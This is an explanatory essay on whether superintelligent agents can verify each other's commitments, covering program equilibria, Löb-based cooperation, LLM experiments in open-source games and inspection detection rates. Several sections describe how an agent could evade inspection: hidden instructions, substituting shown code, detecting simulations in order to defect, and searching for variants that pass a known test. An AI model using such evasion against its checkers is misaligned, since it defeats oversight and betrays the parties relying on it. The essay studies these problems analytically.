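# Can superintelligent agents verify one another's goals and commitments?

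## What one agent would have to verify about another

Verification between agents means checking, before relying on another agent's word, that it will do what it has promised or that it wants what it claims to want. People mostly manage without much verification because they rely on courts, police, reputation and long acquaintance. A contract between strangers, for example, works because a third party will punish whoever breaks it. Superintelligent agents (artificial agents far more capable than humans at nearly everything) might have no third party to enforce their agreements. But they would be software, which can be copied, read and tested in ways a brain can't. Researchers disagree about whether this would let such agents trust one another. The answer affects whether several of them in the same world would reach agreements or end up in arms races and war.

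### Why a promise is not enough

Two agents, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate (for example, by staying disarmed) or defect (by arming in secret), without seeing the other's choice. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between agents A and B, if B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting either way. B can reason identically, so they end up with 1 each when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating. This can happen even if neither agent is stupid or malicious, and talking beforehand doesn't help, because a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs.

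An enforcer changes the payoffs. Suppose a court fines every defector 2.5. Defecting on a cooperator now yields 2.5 instead of 5, and defecting on a defector yields −1.5 instead of 1. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so nobody ends up paying the fine. The essay *Precommitments* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on this point. He counted the right to be sued as an asset because someone who can't be sued can't make a promise worth having.

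Without an enforcer, agents face the commitment problem. A deal that every party prefers to no deal falls through, because each expects the others to break it once they would gain by it. War is the standard example. Suppose everyone knows that country A would beat country B with probability 0.9, and that fighting would cost each side a trillion dollars. Both would be better off rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B on nine of the ten faces. But if B wins the roll, A still has a 0.9 chance of winning a war, so it attacks anyway. This cuts B's chance of staying independent from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, so B refuses to roll. Paying B to surrender fails too, because A can confiscate the payment afterwards. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (Leskelä, 2020), standard theories of international relations attribute the persistence of war mainly to this inability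 to commit, even between nations that would prefer peace.

Repeated dealings reduce the problem among people, who keep their word so that they can find partners in the future. Leskelä doubts that this carries over to agents competing for ever larger prizes. An agent that plans to betray its partner when the stakes are high has good reason to be honest while they are low, and if the betrayal destroys the partner, the agent has no future dealings with it to lose.

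The same problem can arise in games less harsh than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ondras points out in *Lean-Verified Handshake* that rational agents who cannot inspect each other may defect just because defecting is safer. If we lower the 5 in the table to 2.5, cooperating becomes the best reply to a cooperator. But A should cooperate only if it thinks the probability that B will cooperate is above two thirds, and B is in the same position. Two agents who each put that probability at one half will both defect, even though neither would gain by defecting against a cooperator.

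In that milder game, A would only need to learn that B will cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, A has to learn that B will cooperate if A does and not otherwise. An agent that knows its partner will cooperate regardless does best to defect and take the 5, but if B's cooperation depends on A's, A gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives the example of cooperating if and only if the other party has committed to the same strategy. Game theorists call a set of programs that can read one another a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different program. All of this assumes that A can tell what B has committed to.

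### Commitments and goals

A commitment is a restriction on an agent's future actions that holds even when the agent would gain by breaking it, so announcing an intention isn't enough to make one. The textbook example, which Leskelä also uses, is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has committed to not swerving.

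An agent can benefit from having its intentions read. *Precommitments* retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a traveller is dying in the desert and a passing motorist, an expert at reading faces, offers a lift in exchange for $1,000 payable in town. If the traveller always does whatever is most beneficial to them at the moment, they will have no reason to pay once in town, so the motorist sees this and drives off. A traveller who keeps promises gets the lift home and pays the $1,000. So the agent that does the checking (the verifier) and the agent whose promise or goal it checks (the inspected agent) can both want the inspection to succeed. In mutual verification, each agent has both roles.

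People manage some of this through honour. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, treats honour as a peculiarity of human emotion. A very different mind might get the benefits of those emotions by other means, and then it need not keep a deal once the other side has delivered and has nothing left to offer. If so, a verifier can't assume that a machine has honour and has to look for something else that would make it keep its commitments. How much the verifier can see is a matter of degree. The philosopher David Gauthier called people translucent, meaning that others can judge their intentions better than by guesswork but never with certainty. The hope is that machines could come closer to being transparent.

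A commitment concerns some of an agent's actions, while a goal is what its choices tend to bring about across all situations, including ones it has not yet met. More precisely, an agent can be treated as a function *f* that takes a situation *x* and returns an action *f(x)*. A commitment specifies a set of situations *S* and the actions the agent may take in each. The agent is committed if *f(x)* is a permitted action for every *x* in *S*. A claim about a goal covers every situation the agent could ever face, not just those in a specified set.

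"B will build no warships this century" is a bounded claim, unlike "B wants peace", and neither implies the other. B might want conquest but be unable to build a ship because its shipyards are physically locked. Or B might sincerely want peace but break the treaty if it concludes that a fleet would keep the peace better. The bounded claim is easier to state and test, but whoever drafts it has to foresee the situations that matter, and a hostile agent can use whatever the drafter left out, such as missiles. Verifying B's goal would cover those loopholes too, but that is a much larger claim to check.

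Commitments involve a similar trade-off. Leskelä notes that simple automatic devices, such as a system that retaliates in response to a sensor reading, can be easy for outsiders to understand. But they are too simple for most of the contracts that agents would want to write.

More power to commit can also lead to conflict. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs can each lock a successor (a later version of an agent, or a new agent it builds, that acts in its place) into demanding 60% of some resource, and each can verify the other's lock only after a delay. If both lock in before seeing what the other did, their demands add up to 120% and neither can back down.

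### What the verifier has to look at

Source code is the list of instructions that programmers write and a machine carries out. It determines what a conventional program does, but it determines very little of what a neural network does, the kind of system behind today's leading AI. A network's code only specifies a long series of multiplications and additions, and what the network does with an input depends on its weights, the numbers set during training.

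A verifier with white-box access sees the full description of the system, including its code and weights, while one with black-box access sees only the outputs for inputs it chooses. Testing every input is infeasible even when the inputs are short. A system whose input is a string of 300 binary digits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. White-box access removes the need to try every input only if the verifier can work out from the description what the system would do, and having the description doesn't guarantee that it can.

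An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For an input of 300 digits, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 90,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A superintelligent verifier would have far more computing power than any human one, but this would help little with the slower method, because doubling the speed of its machines only lets it handle an input one digit longer in the same time. Whether a superintelligence can solve a hard checking problem therefore depends mostly on whether an efficient algorithm for it exists.

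### Three links

Suppose that B hands A a text, either source code or a file of weights, and promises to build no warships. For A to rely on that promise, three things have to be true:

1. The text implies the promised behaviour. Whatever runs this text will build no warships.
2. The text is what is actually running, and nothing else acts on B's behalf.
3. Both of these stay true after the inspection, for as long as the promise is meant to last.

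Each of these three conditions can fail while the other two hold. B may disclose the program it runs, but with a hidden instruction in it to start the shipyards on a certain date. B may instead disclose a harmless program while a different one runs the shipyards, which is known as substitution. Or B may pass both checks on the day of inspection, then rewrite itself a month later or hand control to a successor that made no commitments.

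A clever reader can help most with the link from text to behaviour, which is a matter of logic and computation. The other two links depend on physical facts about machines, factories and the passage of time, which studying the text cannot settle. Leskelä gives a case that even a perfect reading would miss. An agent changes something in the outside world that will later work in its favour. It then rebuilds itself to be fully legible and invites inspection, but the verifier finds nothing because no sign of the change is left in the agent.

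### Kernel and context

A writer on deals between humans and AIs has proposed two terms for what a verifier trusts after an inspection. The "kernel" is the mechanism the verifier inspects, and the "context" is everything outside it that must also hold for the verifier's interpretation of the inspection to be correct.

In the illustration, a child wants a new video game and promises not to play it during exam week. Parent and child agree to lock the game and the console in a safe with a time delay, and the parent checks that the lock, the delay and the walls are sound. The safe is the kernel, and the parent can now be quite sure that the child won't open it early. The context is the assumption that if the safe is shut, the child is not playing. Examining the safe can't support that assumption, because the child could play at a friend's house or buy another copy. Relying on the safe is better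 than relying on the child's willpower, but the parent still has to trust the safe and a few facts about the neighbourhood.

(An app that alerts the parent whenever someone starts the game would be a different sort of check, since it reports the breach only after it has happened. It is useful to the extent that the parent can still do something about it.)

Two cryptocurrency failures show that the two kinds of trust are separate. In 2016 attackers exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum network, and drained about $50 million. That was a failure of the kernel, and a better inspection of the code could have caught it. In 2022 the currency UST, which was supposed to hold its value at one dollar, collapsed together with its sister currency LUNA, and about $45 billion of market value was lost in under a week. The scheme depended on people continuing to believe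 in it, and it failed when they stopped. The code had no bug, so a proof that it was correct would not have helped the holders.

In B's case, the kernel is the program text. The context includes the assumptions that no other program runs the shipyards and that B will still be running the same text next year. If A found mechanisms for checking these assumptions, they would no longer belong to the context, but each mechanism would be another kernel with its own context.

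### Cheap or hard?

Wei Dai, a writer on AI and decision theory, is most closely associated with the optimistic position. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019), he expects AIs to coordinate "at lower cost and greater scale" than humans can, for example by merging into a single agent that pursues a combination of their goals, an idea he traces back to at least 2009. He argues that agents able to merge would have no use for laws, in reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped that robots would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai adds that an AI designed to let humans shut it down or alter it might be unable to merge with one that lacks this feature, which would put the safer design at a competitive disadvantage.

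The post is short and more or less takes the ability for granted. In the discussion under it, Dai argued more generally that designers will be able to explore a far wider range of minds than biological evolution did, that some of those minds are bound to be much better at coordinating than humans are, and that competition will favour them. This is a reason to expect good coordinators, but it doesn't explain how one of them would know what another will do.

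Several replies challenged that step. One called the claim implausible. Another questioned whether an AI's goals would be stored in a readable form, since they may be spread through a neural network. It added that machines might find coordination harder than people do, because a human is easy to find and punish, whereas a program that can copy itself anywhere can break an agreement and vanish, and because machines might differ from one another far more than people do. A third reply objected that an AI that shows its code may choose which code to show. On readable goals, Dai answered that two AIs need only isolate the parts of their networks that encode what they want, and that AIs for which this is possible would outcompete the rest.

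Leskelä makes the sceptical case at greater length. Early writers on AI safety pictured minds built on elegant principles, with goals in a compact formula that any equally clever agent could read. Progress has come instead from training ever larger networks, and if superhuman systems turn out as messy and opaque as human brains, they may understand one another no better than humans do. They might even do worse, because humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life and independently trained AIs would not, a point Leskelä credits to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Leskelä also notes that researchers have mapped the 302 neurons of the nematode *C. elegans* but still cannot say much about what the worm will do. This example is weak because, as a reader of the post objected, the map shows the worm's wiring but not the strengths of its connections, so it corresponds to a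 network's architecture without its weights, which an AI with white-box access would have.

Leskelä also doesn't think the opacity has to last. Superhuman agents might redesign themselves to be legible because legible agents get better deals. In that case, the first generation would be poor at making commitments, but its successors would be good at it. For Leskelä, the fundamental question is how hard it is to hide one's intentions with great care, compared with how hard it is to detect the hiding. Greater intelligence makes both easier, so knowing that the agents are superintelligent doesn't settle which position is right. Dai's position requires detection to be easier than hiding, and neither side had measurements in 2019 or 2020.

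## Cooperation between agents that can read each other's code

Suppose agents A and B can read each other's code perfectly, and each runs the code it shows. No verifier could count on these conditions, but assuming them helps show the most that transparency could achieve. They are enough for two selfish agents to cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Game theorists model this with a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the text of the other as input and outputs either "cooperate" or "defect", and the players receive the usual payoffs. If *U*(*p*, *q*) is A's payoff when A submits program *p* and B submits program *q*, then a program equilibrium is a pair (*p*, *q*) with *U*(*p*, *q*) ≥ *U*(*p′*, *q*) for every program *p′* that A could submit, and likewise for B.

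The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, but the idea is older. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to the 1980s, when the game theorist Ken Binmore imagined machines exchanging complete descriptions of themselves before a game. Binmore still thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each found a program that cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector.

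### Cooperating with exact copies

McAfee and Howard's program, now usually called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can make this comparison because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text. If A and B both submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot defects, so A gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching, so this is a program equilibrium.

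Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, because no program A submits can get A more than 1 against one that always defects. Letting the agents read each other's code adds the cooperative equilibrium but doesn't remove the one in which both defect.

CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text exactly matches its own. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two CliqueBots will defect on each other if a comment (a note to human readers, which the machine skips) differs between them, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to end up in something like all-out war between incompatible cliques. A designer could give the program a list of approved texts, but then somebody would have to judge every potential partner in advance. Two superintelligences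 with separate origins would almost certainly fail the exact-match test, even if both wanted to cooperate.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

A cares about what B's program does, and programs with different texts can do the same thing. Barasz and colleagues therefore study a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if one exists and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. These axioms can express claims about what programs do because a program's text can be read as a very long number.

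If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never gets 0, because it cooperates only when there is a proof that the other program cooperates. Against a program that always defects, there is no such proof, so FairBot defects and gets 1.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This result is less obvious, because each one cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so both searches seem bound to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and none of them got it right at first (nor had Critch).

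In fact they cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show this, in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is that if a system containing Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. One might expect a system to prove □φ → φ for any φ at all, since this only amounts to trusting its own proofs. But by Löb's theorem it can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway. (The same fact makes it hard for an agent to prove that a successor's reasoning is sound.)

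Now take two FairBots, perhaps by different programmers. Let P be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and Q the statement "the second cooperates with the first". Peano Arithmetic proves each of these lines:

1. □Q → P, and □P → Q. This is how the two programs work: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□P and □Q) → (P and Q). This combines the two halves of line 1.
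3. □(P and Q) → (□P and □Q). Anyone who has a proof of both statements has a proof of each.
4. □(P and Q) → (P and Q). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. P and Q. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

So there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program finds it, and they get 3 each.

Line 5 is the surprising step, and it depends on Löb's theorem, which can be proved as follows. Suppose the system proves □φ → φ. We can construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "□ψ → φ", or in words, "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". If ψ has a proof, then the system proves the equivalent statement □ψ → φ. It can also check the proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ, and therefore φ. This shows that □ψ → □φ, and since □φ → φ by assumption, □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so ψ now has a proof. Therefore □ψ is true, and φ follows.

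A FairBot that has found its proof can't then defect and take the 5, even if, as Critch imagines, the two programs are in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, so that neither answer can affect the other. A program that defects at the last minute is a different program from FairBot, and the other side would have read its code and found no proof that it cooperates. Parfit's traveller in the desert similarly got a lift only by being someone who would pay later.

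Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot will cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages. Barasz and colleagues show that the two versions can use different axioms, as long as both can prove every theorem of some shared, suitable formal system.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 where it could safely have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot looks for this second proof in a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector. FairBot does so only if Peano Arithmetic contains no proof that the defector cooperates, and an inconsistent system would prove everything. PrudentBot cooperates with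 itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

### Proofs of limited length

No computer can search through all proofs, since there are infinitely many. Critch's version of FairBot searches only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. The argument above doesn't automatically apply to this version, because the proof that exists by Löb's theorem might be longer than *k*.

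Critch proves a version of the theorem that accounts for proof length, measured in characters. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the system proves, for all *k*, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. If *f* grows fast enough, the system then proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. The proof again uses a sentence about its own provability, but the characters needed for each step now count toward a limit. Writing down *k* takes about log *k* characters, and checking one proof inside another takes more. Both numbers grow much more slowly than *k*, so the steps fit within the limit when *k* is large enough.

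For two FairBots, *f*(*k*) is *k*, so they cooperate whenever their limit on proof length is large enough. Critch extends this result to any two programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the other will cooperate, as long as each program's limit is higher when its opponent's code is longer. The programs can have different limits and need not resemble each other.

The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Blind search for a proof is also hopeless in practice, because an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 characters. A clever agent would construct the proof directly, as Slepnev did. But an agent that finds no proof can't easily tell whether none exists or it has failed to think of one.

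### A proof system checked by machine

The limited FairBot is called DupocBot in later work, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses the rule. Two CupodBots defect on each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than DupocBot's. Löb's theorem works just as well on proofs of defection, so each finds a proof that the other will defect.

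In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open the question of what DupocBot and CupodBot would do against each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answer it for a particular proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. The system is Peano Arithmetic with two added names, one for each action, and an extra axiom that one name stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. They measure the length of a proof by the number of symbols in it.

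The axioms treat the names "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so swapping them throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them inside DupocBot gives CupodBot, and vice versa. Swapping them everywhere in a match between the two therefore gives the same match with the roles exchanged, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit *k*.

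With the payoffs used here, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. DupocBot defects because it finds no short enough proof that CupodBot will cooperate, even though CupodBot does. Its code contains no instruction to exploit anyone. An agent's default action when it finds no proof can therefore be as important as how it responds to a proof.

Duclaux and colleagues also formalized the whole theory in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program (the kernel) checks every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took two months. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it. The kernel checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, so a reader has to trust only the kernel, the underlying library and ten definitions. About 96,000 of the lines prove something Critch had largely assumed, that the system can check its own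 proofs without their becoming unmanageably long.

The checking found an error. Critch, Dennis and Russell had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect", and had claimed that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. It actually defects against every opponent. If the program could prove that it defects, it could also prove the whole statement, because "I cooperate" would be false, and so it would defect. Löb's theorem then implies that a proof that it defects exists. Since experts can get a three-line program wrong, agents that rely on arguments of this kind will want them checked.

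Twelve programs make 78 pairings, counting each program against itself, and Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of them. The other nine depend on an open question in logic: whether the proof system can prove in about *n* symbols that it has no contradiction of length *n*. The same question decides whether two PrudentBots with a single limit of *k* symbols per proof cooperate. A PrudentBot with unlimited proofs can use a stronger system to show that another program's search fails, but a limited one must do so within *k* symbols, and the proof may need more symbols than the search allowed.

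### Cooperating by simulation

A program could run the other program instead of proving what it will do. If both programs simply do this, they never finish, because A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a solution from 2019. With a small probability *e*, the program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it runs the other program, with its own source code as the input, and copies the result. Oesterheld calls this program the ε-grounded Fair Bot, shortened here to "grounded bot".

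When two grounded bots play with *e* = 0.1, the program at each level has a 0.1 chance of cooperating without simulating anything, which ends the chain. The chain is therefore 1/0.1 = 10 levels deep on average, counting the real program as the first, and it goes past 50 levels in only about one game in 200. The innermost program cooperates and each program above it copies the one below, so both players cooperate every time and get 3 each.

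A program that always defects meets cooperation one time in ten and defection otherwise, so it gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average. A program that flips a coin gets about 2.4, which is still less than 3. In general, constant defection gets 5*e* + (1 − *e*), which is no more than 3 as long as *e* is at most one half. A smaller *e* leaves defectors with less but takes longer to run. With *e* = 0.01, a defector gets 1.04 and the average chain is 100 levels deep.

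The grounded bot can be exploited a little. Against a constant defector it gets a payoff of 0.9, while FairBot would get 1. It also relies on the other program being unable to tell a simulation from the real game. A program that could tell them apart would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game, and get 5.

Simulation has the advantage that nobody needs to understand the program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but one can always run it.

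The method fails with three players because each program has two others to simulate. With *e* = 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so their number can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below *e*. If there are none, it makes its opening move. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs with one or more numbers removed from the front of the list, so that each simulated program acts as if it were at an earlier stage. It then responds to what they did, as a player in a repeated game would. The simulations can't be nested more deeply than the original count, so the process almost always ends. This fix requires a shared source of randomness. Without one, no program that works by simulation can support every equilibrium that text-matching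 programs can.

### Which programs cooperate with each other

Oesterheld shows that A's and B's programs cooperate even if A's designers choose proof and B's choose simulation. Let F be "FairBot cooperates with the grounded bot" and G "the grounded bot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so □G → F. The grounded bot copies FairBot, so F → G. Together these give □G → G, and by Löb's theorem G is provable. FairBot therefore cooperates, and so does the grounded bot.

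PrudentBot needs a small adjustment to cooperate with the grounded bot, which cooperates with a constant defector a tenth of the time. If PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against a constant defector with certainty, it rejects the grounded bot. If the required probability is at most 1 − *e* (0.9 in this case), the two cooperate. Oesterheld concludes that FairBot, PrudentBot, the grounded bot and one further proof-based program all cooperate with each other, and that every pair of them is an equilibrium, but CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

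The table gives each program's average payoff against four opponents, with *e* = 0.1 and no limit on the length of proofs.

| | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Constant cooperator | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Grounded bot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

This helps agents with different designers because they don't have to agree on a method in advance, though they must all want the same outcome, mutual cooperation.

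### Too many equilibria

Many other outcomes are possible. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, which describes all the payoffs that equilibria can produce. Apart from some technical restrictions to make sure that the programs halt, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The players could get these payoffs by some choice of strategies, each randomising independently of the others.
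- Each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others were trying to keep its payoff as low as possible.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the amount a player can secure is 1. Mutual cooperation meets both conditions, but so do much less equal arrangements. Suppose A submits a program that defects unless the text of B's program matches one particular program, in which case it tosses a coin to choose between cooperating and defecting. B submits that program, which cooperates with A's program and defects against all others. A then gets 4 on average and B gets 1.5. B has no reason to switch, because any other program would get it at most 1.

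In the mirror-image equilibrium, B gets 4 and A gets 1.5. If each agent submits its half of the equilibrium it prefers, the texts don't match, so both defect and get 1 each. Reading each other's code perfectly doesn't prevent this, because the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium to choose. The agents still have to bargain over that choice, and they face the same danger as the two AIs that each locked in a demand for 60%.

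Duclaux and colleagues tested whether evolution would make the choice for the agents. They took eight simple programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, a constant cooperator and a constant defector, and simulated populations in which any program that earns more than the average becomes more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations became fully cooperative. After they added two programs, one that cooperates with everybody except DupocBot and one that cooperates with everybody except CupodBot, 97.5% still did. This is some reason to expect cooperation to win out over defection. But none of these programs is designed to hold out for an unequal split like 4 and 1.5, so the simulations don't show how agents would settle who gets more.

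### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people wrote all the programs in this literature. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had large language models write them instead. They first tested whether models can understand such programs, using 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. The models had to predict from a strategy's code whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the code to get the right answer.

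OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% when random strings replaced all the names in it. The small drop suggests that the model was mostly following the logic rather than recognising a famous strategy by its name. Still, it got about one program in eight wrong on an easy question, which was how a program would respond to an opponent that always does the same thing. An agent in a program game has to answer a harder question, which is how the other program will respond to the agent's own code. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

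In the second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 played against each other for ten rounds. In each round, both copies wrote a strategy in English and turned it into a Python program. The two programs, each able to read the other's code, then played ten turns of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as above. Before writing its next program, each copy could read its opponent's last one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped, for example through misleading code. They ran each pairing ten times and repeated the experiment with a game about collecting coins on a grid.

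The models told to deceive made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they wrote feints into their code, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. The cooperative models put most of their effort into countermeasures. This is mild evidence that readable code protects honest players, at least when the deceiver and its target are equally capable, as they were here. The result may not hold when the deceiver is much better at writing code than its target is at reading it.

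Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) independently worked on a similar idea in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. Their language model reads the opponent's code, writes a program that responds to it as well as possible, and revises the program using its scores and automatic tests for bugs. They report that this works in several coordination games and in a foraging game on a grid. Players in these games mostly want the same thing, so the games are a weaker test of trust than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lin and colleagues chose source code because they consider a neural network's weights incomprehensible to other agents. In both projects, the models read short programs written by other models, not the models themselves.

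### The code shown must be the code run

In these experiments, the researchers' software collected the programs and ran them exactly as submitted. The theory's rules include a similar mechanism. It is a much weaker enforcer than a court, since it punishes nobody and doesn't dictate what the programs should do. But it guarantees that the program A reads is the one that plays, and agents with no common enforcer would have to get that guarantee some other way.

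Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can replace any program they submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. They prove that if both players can do this, the program game has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game (leaving aside players who choose their programs at random). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, take any pair of programs that cooperate. Player A can substitute a lookalike that defects. B's program can't detect the difference, so it still cooperates, and A gets 5 instead of 3. The same substitution works against every cooperative pair, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. Between this case and perfect transparency are many degrees of partial transparency, where an inspection catches some substitutions and misses others.

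## How reliable an inspection must be and what it costs

An inspection that misses some cheaters can still make honesty the better policy. How many it can miss depends on how much a cheater would gain from a betrayal.

### The detection rate that deters cheating

Suppose A inspects B before they play. If B is honest, both cooperate and B gets R = 3. If B intends to defect, the inspection exposes it with probability *p*, the detection rate. A then defects too, and B gets P = 1. With probability 1 − *p* the inspection misses, A cooperates, and B gets T = 5. Cheating therefore earns *p*P + (1 − *p*)T on average, and honesty is at least as good if

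R ≥ *p*P + (1 − *p*)T, which is the same as *p* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs this is 2/4, so exposing half of all intended betrayals is enough. The limit of one half on the grounded bot's *e* is the same condition, since *e* is its chance of missing a constant defector. If a successful betrayal is worth 1,000 instead of 5, *p* has to be at least 997/999, or about 0.998.

This calculation assumes that B is still deciding whether to cheat. If some agents will cheat however likely they are to be caught, A needs to know what share *q* of the agents that pass its inspection are cheaters. Dealing with an agent that passed gives A (1 − *q*)R + *q*S on average, and walking away gives it P. Dealing is at least as good as walking away if *q* ≤ (R − P)/(R − S). With the standard payoffs, A can tolerate up to two cheaters in every three agents that pass. If A's payoff from being betrayed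 is −1,000, it can tolerate about one in 500.

| B's payoff from betraying A | Detection rate needed | A's payoff when betrayed | Largest tolerable share of cheaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.78 | −10 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.98 | −100 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | −1,000 | 0.2% |

The share of cheaters among the agents that pass also depends on how many there were before the inspection. If one agent in ten is a cheater, a detection rate of 0.9 leaves 1.1% cheaters among those that pass. That is low enough if the loss from a betrayal is 100, but not if it is 1,000.

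Each tenfold increase in the stakes cuts the permissible errors roughly tenfold, which is a problem for agents that might win everything by betrayal. They could keep the stakes of each deal low. A reader of Leskelä's post suggested that agents could use their early dealings to steer towards a world where many small interactions decide the important outcomes. For example, if two agents disarm in stages, and a betrayal at any one stage is worth only 5, a detection rate of one half is enough at each stage.

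### False alarms

Inspections can also flag honest agents. If this happens with probability *f*, an honest B gets (1 − *f*)R + *f*P, and the detection rate needed rises to (T − R + *f*(R − P))/(T − P). With the standard payoffs this is 0.5 + 0.5*f*, so a false-alarm rate of 0.2 raises the requirement from 0.5 to 0.6. At high stakes the requirement is already close to 1, so false alarms barely raise it, but the lost deals still reduce payoffs. If two honest agents inspect each other and either one's alarm cancels the deal, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 lets 81% of deals go ahead, and each agent gets 2.62 on average instead of 3.

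A might repeat a weak inspection to make it more reliable. Nine independent inspections that each expose a cheater half the time will all miss it in only one of 512 cases, which meets the 0.998 standard. But if each inspection also flags 5% of honest agents, an honest agent will pass all nine only 63% of the time. The inspections also may not be independent, because a cheater that A's method cannot detect will pass all nine.

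### Tests that the cheater knows in advance

A cheater that knows the test can search for a program the test will miss. Suppose B can run A's test in private. B writes 300 variants of a deceptive program, and the test would catch each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that the test catches all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So with probability about 95%, B finds at least one variant that passes and submits it. If the test caught each variant with probability 0.9999, B would need about 30,000 variants for the same chance, which is a small obstacle for a fast machine.

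A known test therefore has no fixed detection rate. The *p* in the formula must be the detection rate for the best-hidden cheater that B can find with its time and computing power. The independence assumption favours B here, because 300 variants that share a flaw the test detects will all fail.

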